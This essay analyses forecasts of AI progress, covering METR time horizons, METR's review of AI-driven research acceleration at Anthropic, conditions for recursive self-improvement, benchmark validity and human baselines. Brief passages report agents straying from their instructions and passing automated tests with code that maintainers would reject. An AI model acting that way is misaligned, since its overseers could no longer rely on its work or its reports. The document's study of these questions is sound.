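A company can also speed up progress by moving compute from one use to another. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, at first used only a small part of the training budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, predicts that growth will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

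For example, suppose a company's training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and the share it gives to reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% in the first year and to 50% in the second. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 45-fold in the first year and 22.5-fold in the second. After that the share can at most double, and once it stops rising, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total training compute. A trend fitted to the first two years would therefore include the effect of an increase in share that cannot happen again.

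Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a steeper trend, which fits this account fairly well. The new technique would explain the jump, and its growing share of compute would explain the steeper trend. But a lasting improvement in how companies train models would produce the same pattern. The two explanations predict different trends only once the technique's share of compute stops rising, and companies don't publish that share. METR saw Anthropic's training compute broken down by use, but Anthropic redacted a detailed description of those data.

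So far the slowdown hasn't come. The doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's newest suite works out to tenfold growth a year, the same rate the post had given at the start of 2026. The prediction still has until the end of 2027 to come true. If growth continues, the argument about reinforcement learning could still be right, because another source of progress may have taken over.

### What METR found at Anthropic

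AI itself is the obvious candidate for sustaining progress, since better models can help a company build the next ones sooner. Until November 2026, outsiders had to judge how strong this feedback was mostly from what the companies chose to publish.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined unreleased models' benchmark scores, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute and the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

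METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's index scores since October 2025. On Whitfill and colleagues' figures, effective compute previously grew at a rate of 2.77 a year. If index scores track effective compute, the rate is now 1.9 times as high, or 5.27. Training compute still contributes 1.50 of that, so better algorithms and training methods must contribute the other 3.77, about three times as much as before. This raises the algorithmic share from 0.46 to 0.71, which is the bottom row of the table, where a shortage of compute has the least effect.

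METR also calculated the speed-up in other ways and got figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its real progress, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The first explanation would make 1.9 an overestimate, since part of the rise would be Anthropic catching up.

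The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, using a different argument. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, he argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that a larger run usually brings a one-off jump. Anthropic's figures make this plausible. Its index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend. A year at 1.9 times the old rate adds about 26 points. Subtracting the 5.8 leaves about 20, or 1.5 times the old rate. Ord's argument doesn't contradict METR on compute, because a company's compute can grow steadily while its largest training runs come at irregular intervals.

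The models that Anthropic trained after Mythos kept up the faster pace, which counts against Ord's view. Rodriguez also cites the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence and the test scores were only the part that Anthropic left in. That may well be true, but readers have to trust evidence they can't examine. Rodriguez finds firmer support in Tadepalli, who used public data to check whether the comparison with other companies undermined METR's result. Tadepalli had expected to cast doubt on the result, but the data convinced him it was right.

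### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is very unsure of its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and believes that other causes played a large part when it began in late 2025. Rodriguez says that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which fits an AI explanation but is weak evidence when several things changed at once.

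In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. If researchers produce twelve times as many ideas but have the same number of chips, most of those ideas will have to wait.

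Kwa (2026) uses the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much researchers' output has grown. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Research output must have grown less than eightfold, because coding is only part of research and people write less essential code when code takes less effort to write. Under several standard economic models, Kwa still finds that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher produces. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is a strong assumption for machine-written code. Other METR staff disagree with his modelling assumptions and his conclusion.

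Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, but there were some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. METR says its estimate may be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further, or too high if METR underestimates the share of progress that had nothing to do with AI.

The redactions make all this hard to weigh. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Even with the full evidence, METR's team disagreed about how to interpret it.

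Anthropic had already set its threshold for this kind of acceleration at two years of progress in one. In August it reported a speed-up of "less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez writes that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic has since stated in a stock market filing that it has crossed its threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little when the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

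### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without causing progress to keep accelerating. A company might make progress twice as fast for several years and then slow down as the easy ideas run out. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each improvement has to add more than enough research capacity to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next one.

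Tadepalli's paper splits this condition in two. AI has to use less compute on the research tasks it can already do, so that a fixed stock of chips can support more AI workers. It also has to take over more of the tasks that only people can do. Fast progress on either one can't make up for slow progress on the other. Suppose research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and people still have to do a tenth of the work. Then even unlimited AI labour can raise output only tenfold, because output is limited by how fast people can do their share. If AI could do every task but never needed less compute, the number of AI workers a fixed stock of chips could support would never grow.

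For the first condition, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research labour:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

The break-even ratio is 1. At a ratio of 1.07, doubling the total research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, only slightly more than the doubling the next step requires. Published central estimates of similar ratios range from about 0.8 to 4.

The second condition depends on how much research AI can do, which Tadepalli estimates from METR's time horizon. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He then estimates how working hours are spread over tasks of different lengths, using the 96 longer tasks in METR's suite that have human completion times. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60% of the work that people still have to do. That gives a ratio of 3.45, where 1 is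 again the break-even value.

The 60% depends on very few tasks. Only 15 of the 96 took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli fits his curve to all the tasks above one hour instead of four, the share handed over with each doubling falls to about 30%. The second condition still holds with the other inputs at their central values, so the outcome depends on the first. When he varied all the inputs within their ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of a runaway process, since the ranges come from noisy data on past AI development.

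The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. He cites an attempt by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to measure how easily extra researchers can replace it. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that more labour could readily make up for less compute. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was about zero, meaning that labour could not replace compute. A company full of AI researchers could keep accelerating with the chips it has if the first result holds, but if the second does, those researchers would mostly wait for chips, and growth in AI would again depend on growth in compute. A 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues on the economics of recursive self-improvement also separates what AI can do from what it costs to do it, but concentrates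 on directly measuring how strongly progress responds to its inputs. Such measurements would need fewer assumptions than Tadepalli's model, though he thinks his approach makes better use of historical data.

METR's findings are some evidence for the more explosive view, because they show progress speeding up while training compute grew no faster than before. But Anthropic's chips and staff were growing throughout, so the findings don't show what would happen if the other inputs stopped growing.

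### If people decide to slow down

Every date calculated from the trend assumes that companies and governments let it continue. The AI Futures Project's forecasters explicitly make their forecast for 2027 conditional on this.

That condition became uncertain in 2026. On 12 September, while METR was working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. This support doesn't show that development has slowed, and Anthropic itself finished training another unreleased model in September or October.

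How much a slowdown matters depends on its form. If all progress stopped for six months and then resumed at the old rate, every date would move back six months, whether for tasks that take a person a working month or a working life. If companies stopped only the largest training runs but kept improving their algorithms, they might make up part of the delay afterwards. A lasting limit on the growth of compute would lengthen every later doubling, so it would delay the most distant targets most. Tadepalli suggests that regulators who want to prevent a runaway process should target efficiency, where a reduction of about 6% in the returns to research would bring his central estimate down to break-even. But efficiency estimates differ by a factor of ten, so regulators could not tell whether 6% was enough.

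A forecaster can allow for all this by assigning it a probability. Someone who gives a 50% chance that AI will reach some level by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, should give an overall chance of 40%.

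## Whether test results carry over to human work

Even if the horizon keeps doubling, the trend describes only METR's tasks. Premise 4 also requires external validity, the degree to which a test result holds for work outside the test. Measured horizons have both greatly understated and greatly overstated what agents can do on other work. In early 2026, AI agents wrote software that would take people weeks or months, far beyond their measured horizons. In October 2026, by OpenAI's estimate, agents failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

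### Tasks that a computer can mark

METR needs tasks that a program can score, which excludes a lot of ordinary work. Witkin bases his argument on five differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues list. Automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgments. The system never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks involve a scarce resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. The environment usually changes only when the system changes it. An engineer who moves a live customer database to new machines faces most of these difficulties at once, because customers keep changing the data during the move and a wrong deletion may be permanent.

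Kwa and colleagues also rated every task of a minute or longer on 16 such "messiness" factors. No model they tested scored above 30% on the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. But the models improved on messy tasks at about the same rate as on tidy ones, which suggests that messiness shortens the horizon without changing its doubling time. The 30% figure also dates from early 2025, when the best horizons were about an hour.

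Witkin's point about memorisation is harder to answer. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions that models may have seen in training. If newer models have seen more of these solutions, the trend line is too steep as well as too high.

An agent can also pass an automatic test without doing acceptable work. According to METR's *Notes* page, METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, an agent that passes 60% of the tests would produce acceptable work about 30% of the time. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes whatever their size, acceptance could never exceed 50%, and no model could have a 50% horizon above zero. Maintainers probably find less to object to in small changes,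 so the real effect should be milder. In an earlier METR study of 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which Rein summarises, agents often wrote working code that was hard to use as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

METR points out that the agents in the March comparison might have done better with feedback. Human contributors get comments and revise their work, and an agent can fix bad formatting after a single remark. But a person still has to read the code and make the remark, and METR's horizon doesn't include that labour.

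In his note for METR, Kwa argues that the problem may persist because anything a computer can grade can also serve as a training exercise, and AI companies train heavily on such exercises. To avoid overstating real ability, a test would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training material, which he considers hard to achieve.

Test results can also understate how well agents do real work when that work is as easy to check as a test. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions agents that wrote a browser or a C compiler, or ported a very large game, all from precise specifications. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons would have suggested. METR's *Research* page describes a similar result from April 2026 on the MirrorCode benchmark, where agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line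 program. A single horizon therefore averages over tasks on which the same system's abilities differ greatly.

### Why a 50% success rate may be too low

Marcus argues that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that a graph of 50% success doesn't address it. How much this matters depends on the cost of finding a failure. Suppose a task would take a person t minutes, checking the agent's attempt takes c minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, delegating it takes an average of

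c + (1 − p) × t minutes,

which saves time only if c is less than p × t. For an hour-long task with a 50% success rate, a ten-minute check brings the average down to 40 minutes. A forty-minute check raises it to 70, and the person would have done better to work alone.

A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can check work with almost no effort, so a 50% success rate is already very useful. A lawyer may need nearly as long to check an opinion as to write one. Kwa thinks that some critical, hard-to-verify tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

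The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty for a model. GPT-5, for example, always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon. The share of tasks a model always fails falls only gradually as tasks get shorter, so they must be much shorter before it succeeds on 80% of them. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours and its 80% horizon is about 4 hours, a gap of at least two doublings. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder reported horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a gap of nearly three and a half doublings.

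Part of that second gap may come from the method. METR fits one curve with two adjustable numbers to all of a model's results, so better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. The hypothetical model from earlier completed 7, 6, 4, 2 and 1 of its eight runs at each length on tasks of 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 minutes. If its successor did equally well on the three shorter tasks and completed four of eight runs on each of the longer two, its 50% horizon would rise from about one hour to six. Its 80% horizon would fall from between nine and ten minutes to about five, although it did no worse on any task. This happens because the curve flattens to fit the new successes, which lowers the success rate it predicts on short tasks. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve but says there are too few tasks to fit one.

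Current task suites can't measure a 99% horizon. METR explains that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times. Many more tasks would also be needed. An agent with a true success rate of 95% completes 20 tasks in a row 36% of the time, so a perfect score on 20 tasks can't distinguish it from an agent at 99%. With the 300 tasks of each length that Kwa recommends, an agent at 99% would fail about three, and five broken tasks would be enough to obscure this result. The tasks would also have to be varied enough to include the problems that make the agent fail in actual use.

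METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is a reasonable default, but it extends a pattern seen at two success rates to one that nobody has measured, and even the 50% and 80% horizons can diverge for a while, as they did with Opus 4.5.

### What an employee knows

METR has in mind a new hire or freelancer, who lacks the earlier conversations, unwritten habits and years with the same code that an established employee draws on. In METR's small comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio holds generally, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) corresponds to only 9 to 33 hours of work by someone who knows the project well.

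An agent can read a code base faster than any new employee, which should make up for some of the context it lacks, but it has no access to knowledge that nobody wrote down. METR ran a randomised trial with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects, where outside help should be least useful. The developers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 than without them. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is better evidence about the value of context than about current agents.

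Witkin also criticizes the human times because METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers earned more. METR offered bonuses too. On a task that took people four hours on average, someone paid $80 an hour could earn another $80 by spending an extra hour, but would get $160 for succeeding and another $320 for beating everyone else's time. The bonuses therefore encouraged speed mainly in people who thought they could finish first. If the others took longer than they needed to, the time horizons are too long, but the doubling time is wrong only if this slowed them more on some lengths of task than on others.

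### Whether software stands for other work

*The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 essay by Marcus and Ernest Davis, praises the care that went into METR's problems but rejects human completion time as the scale. How long it takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on the passage's length. Marcus and Davis suggest that one could assemble two reasonable collections of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 might score 50% on both. The model's time horizon would then differ 40-fold between the two collections, or by more than five doublings. They also ask where songwriting would go on the graph, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade.

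Marcus and Davis are right that a time horizon is specific to the collection of tasks used to measure it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that updating the task suite showed how important it is to define that collection. The trend still has meaning, because a forecaster can compare successive models on the same collection. METR also applied its method to nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. The time horizons differed greatly across benchmarks, but their doubling times were generally similar to the seven months found for software.

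Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, while METR measured about two hours for the same model on software. This 60-fold difference is about six doublings. Coffee-making will therefore trail software by about two years if both horizons double every four months, or three and a half years if they double every seven months.

Kwa also mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of priced programming jobs. Price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, so success should have fallen as price rose, and Kwa still doesn't know why it didn't. If the relation between a job's length and a model's success fails widely for paid work, an employer could not use a longer horizon to tell which jobs a model can do.

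The nine benchmarks don't fully resolve Marcus and Davis's objection, because they too consist of tasks that somebody prepared and scored. The essay argues that companies have probably created extra training data for software benchmarks, and that progress may differ in fields where answers are harder to verify. To check this, researchers need results from work that wasn't designed as a test.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

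Two AI companies published such results in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. OpenAI uses the term for a system that people direct and that can handle clearly specified research jobs, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published newer success rates on 18 November in a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the figures for work that agents completed without human intervention.

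| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and the human times are estimates. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Researchers may learn which tasks suit an agent, which would raise the success rate even if the agent stayed the same. The success rate would understate the improvement if researchers gave better agents harder tasks of the same length.

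Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch them, and 25% of those to write software for running finished models. From August to October, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. The low success rate on software is surprising, given how well agents do on software benchmarks. Task length may explain some of the difference, since checking on a training run may be a shorter task than writing software to run a finished model.

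The "research intern" claim is compatible with these figures because OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a success rate. Extending a curve through the two October values to 24-hour tasks gives a success rate of about one in six. A system with that success rate can do some three-day tasks but would fail most of them.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to calculate horizons at 80% success. The results are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Google's data come from a chart similar to OpenAI's, covering a single period, that it published with Gemini Argon. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools. METR's chart would imply horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, using the rule that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index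 double the 80% horizon. These benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. *AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario of rapid progress, overestimated real task lengths by more than a factor of 100.

Much of the gap probably comes from the two scales using different people's hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the systems they work on, METR's contractor ratio would account for a factor of 5 to 18. Messier tasks, stricter standards and any other differences would account for the remaining factor of about 2 to 7. The benchmark-based estimates are also uncertain, because nobody measured them with timed tasks. An index score five points too high would double the apparent gap.

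Agents with a short horizon can still be useful. Infobae reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The choice was hypothetical, and the respondents work for the company that makes the model, but such a lopsided result is hard to dismiss entirely. Researchers can start many agents at once, discard the failures and keep what works. Researchers also told OpenAI that agents lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that needed close review before anyone scaled it up.

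### A fixed gap or a growing one

If real work always trails the benchmark by the same factor, progress on real work will only arrive later than forecast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 35 months if it doubles every seven. Naam acknowledges that even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings. But he also makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

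The table starts from his figure of 16 minutes in mid-October 2026 and shows when the 80% horizon for real research tasks would reach an eight-hour day and a working month.

| Doubling time for real tasks | Working day (8 hours) | Working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | June 2028 | November 2029 |
| 7 months | August 2029 | March 2032 |
| 19 months | July 2034 | June 2041 |

If the benchmark horizon also doubles every four months, the gap stays fixed in the first row and grows in the other two. The 19 months comes from a rough calculation with OpenAI's published success rates. If the rates for the two ranges apply at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives an 80% horizon that rises only from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. The same calculation gives a 50% horizon that rises from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, a doubling time of five months.

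So the same data support nearly opposite conclusions, depending on the success rate. The 50% result is more reliable because the 50% horizon is close to the lengths of the tasks in the data, while the 80% horizon is far shorter. The published percentages are rounded to whole numbers, and that alone means the March 80% horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October one from 12 to 21. The curve also became flatter between March and October, as in the hypothetical case where better results on long tasks lowered the 80% horizon. Naam may have used more of OpenAI's data than these four percentages, but any estimate at 80% is sensitive to the curve's shape for short tasks.

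In March, agents succeeded at 23% of tasks that take two to four hours. In October, they succeeded at 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. Even without a fitted curve, the task length they can handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months in this range, unless a change in what researchers delegate explains the improvement. The five-month doubling time at 50% success is longer than the 3.6 months from METR's newest suite, so the gap may be growing at that success rate too, by about 90% a year if both rates hold.

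Naam's case for a large gap is therefore much stronger than his case for a rapidly growing one. Google's data can't show whether the gap is growing because they cover only one period. A fixed set of real assignments, given to each new model and judged by the same people, would remove the problem of changing delegation, although the assignments would gradually become outdated.

### Work that needs judgment

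METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents at AI companies performed better on tasks where progress was easier to verify. They completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when the task was to rebuild a program, find security flaws or make code run faster. They were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary might do.

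Research requires a lot of such judgment. In 2026, researchers gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, failed to abandon dead ends, and strayed from their instructions. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders were judging answers to their own questions. But the agents failed at deciding what to do next, and METR's tasks require little of this because they have clear goals.

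METR has begun to test this kind of work directly. The November 2026 evaluation by Kinniment and colleagues included designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Models in it remained weaker at judgment than at checkable work. Scoring arguments is hard to grade because there is no answer key, so human judges have to set the standard. If two qualified judges agree on 70% of the arguments, a model that agrees with the first judge 70% of the time has matched the second. A model that reaches 90% may have better judgment, or it may only have learned the first judge's tastes.

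OpenAI researchers' accounts suggest that agents are starting to contribute ideas in at least one area, pretraining, which is the first and largest stage of training. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections about two models, so they can't establish a trend. METR's horizon would not capture such a contribution, because it measures tasks that a system completes alone.

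## Past humans, present humans and humans with AI

The human baseline in OpenAI's internal poll was a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. An engineer with a 2026 model or a team of five would have been harder to beat. Premise 5 of the argument, that the humans machines overtake are the ones who matter, therefore depends on details such as the humans' experience, their AI tools and how many of them work together. Most claims that a machine has passed "humans" omit several of these details.

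### Whose performance counts

CheXNet, a program that Stanford researchers published in 2017, looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did better than three of the four radiologists it was compared with. A headline writer could accurately describe it as better than the average radiologist in the study, worse than the best one, or far better than almost everyone alive, since fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist.

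A human baseline can also come from a group. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few examples. The average test-taker solved 60% of the puzzles, while the group as a whole solved 100%, partly because the makers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. A system that scores 80% beats the average person by 20 points and falls 20 points short of the group. The group also gets much of its advantage from having more tries. If five people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 99% (1 − 0.4⁵). A machine that makes five attempts gets the same advantage if somebody picks out the right answer for it.

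Taking the best of several attempts is common when experts are expensive. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design machine learning experiments and interpret the results. They recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, assigned at least two to each of eight tasks, and kept only the best attempt on each task. There were three experts per task on average, and the best of three people chosen at random is, on average, at the 75th percentile of their group. Averaging the same attempts would have given a lower human baseline.

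Jaffe and Sherburn paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one high-end processor, spread over at most 120 hours. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all their code, as it did for the models under test.

On these terms, the experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, about 32 times the model's $282. The tasks were unusually clear, though. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The experts never attempted this harder version, so we can't tell whether they would have fallen as far.

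People can also be cheaper than AI. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a version of the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Paid online workers averaged about 64%, although on a different selection of puzzles. But o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, at an estimated cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person could do one for about $5.

The word "superhuman" doesn't specify any of these choices, or how reliable the system must be. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks whether a chess program that beat a world champion but lost to an amateur would be "good at chess". Something similar has happened in Go, where amateurs have beaten very strong programs with odd strategies that would not fool a human player. Burden proposes measuring how demanding a problem a system can reliably handle, such as the largest maze it can solve, because an average score depends on the mix of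 problems in the test. A forecaster who predicts superhuman AI by 2030 might mean that it will beat the average professional at any price, or that it will beat every specialist at lower cost and without odd weaknesses, and these events could be many years apart.

### Three baselines and their crossing dates

Even after researchers have settled all of this, they still have to choose a date for the people and say whether those people have AI. Let A(t) be the performance of the best AI at date t, and let H(s, tools) be the performance of people of date s with the stated tools, on the same scale. AI has passed

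- the fixed past baseline when A(t) > H(s₀, no AI), where s₀ is a past date that never changes;
- the contemporary unaided baseline when A(t) > H(t, no AI);
- the contemporary assisted baseline when A(t) > H(t, AI of date t).

Mixtures are possible too. The rival in OpenAI's poll was H(2026, AI of 2024), a present-day engineer with an outdated tool.

Suppose people are 10 points ahead of AI today, AI gains 5 points a year, and people working without AI gain 1. AI passes today's people after 10/5 = 2 years. By then, the people of the day are 2 points better than today's, so AI needs a little longer to catch them. It closes the gap by only 4 points a year and passes them after 10/4 = 2.5 years. In general, with a gap of G points, a gain of a per year for AI and b for people, the crossing times are

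G / a for the fixed past baseline, and G / (a − b) for the contemporary unaided one.

| People's gain per year | Years until AI passes today's people | Years until AI passes the people of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2 | 2 |
| 1 point | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 points | 2 | 5 |
| 4 points | 2 | 10 |
| 5 points | 2 | Never |

In the last row, AI surpasses everyone who took the test in the starting year but never catches up with people taking it at the same time. The crossing date is most sensitive to people's rate of gain when that rate is close to AI's. Raising people's gain from 3 points to 4 delays the crossing by five years, while raising it from 0 to 1 delays it by six months.

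The time horizon needs a version for doubling times. If the horizon doubles every d months against fixed human times, and people double their working speed every D months, the horizon measured against the people of the day doubles every

d × D / (D − d) months.

If the time horizon doubles every 4 months, it grows from 16 hours in April 2026 to a working year in August 2028. If people doubled their speed every ten years, the doubling time would be 4.1 months, and the date would move only to September 2028. If they doubled their speed every year, the doubling time would be 6 months and the date October 2029. People are unlikely to double their speed every year just by learning, but they might do it for a while by using better AI. For a trend as fast as METR's, whether AI is compared with assisted or unaided people therefore matters much more than ordinary learning does.

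### Why an assisted person should never lose

There is a simple argument that AI can never pass the contemporary assisted baseline. A person who works with the best AI of the day can give it the whole task and hand in the result unchanged. That person then scores exactly what the AI scores. So somebody who chooses sensibly between their own answer and the AI's should do at least as well as the AI:

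H(t, AI of date t) ≥ A(t).

If this deference argument is right, AI alone can never surpass humans with AI, however good it becomes. But that would not show that the humans contribute anything. By the same reasoning, no calculator has ever surpassed a child with a calculator, even though the child does none of the long division.

The argument also needs premises that often fail in practice. People must know when to defer. Suppose a person overrides the AI on a share o of the questions. On those questions, the AI's answer was right with frequency q and the person's with frequency r. The pair then scores

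A + o × (r − q).

An AI that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly might work with a person who overrides it on 12 of them. If the AI was right on 6 of those 12 and the person is right on 4, the pair scores 88, two fewer than the AI alone. The pair's score depends on how many of the overridden questions each gets right, not on the person's average skill. Someone who would score only 60 alone can still help if they override only the answers they know to be wrong. This gets harder as AI improves. If the AI gets 99 questions right, an override can help on only one question, which the person has to find among the 100.

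Deferring must also add no delay, but a person takes time to read the AI's answer and decide whether to trust it. In a task that rewards speed, such as trading, a person could agree with the AI every time and still do worse than the AI working alone. The person also needs access to the same AI, with the same budget. Somebody with an ordinary subscription cannot defer to a model that a company keeps for internal use, or to one running on thousands of processors.

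People with AI sometimes do worse than people alone, even though they could always ignore the AI. As evidence, the note that introduced the expenditure horizon (METR, 2026) cites METR's randomised trial, in which AI tools slowed down experienced developers. The developers could have stopped using the tools whenever this happened, but presumably they didn't notice.

It is more useful to ask whether the person still adds anything, which can be measured as H(t, AI of date t) − A(t). The person improves the result if this difference is positive, has no effect if it is zero, and makes the result worse if it is negative.

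A person's contribution when working with AI may be quite different from the work they did before. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software teams of people and AI agents. With capable agents, 88 to 90% of the developers' coding time went to fixing bugs, while agents wrote the features and looked for faults. About 61% of the spending on agents went to security audits, code review and tests. Teams with capable agents were cheaper than all-human teams in almost every scenario, but at realistic project speeds most of the money still went to developers. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about agents, but they illustrate how people could be indispensable to a project while writing almost none of its new features.

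### Matching an old record and beating the current one

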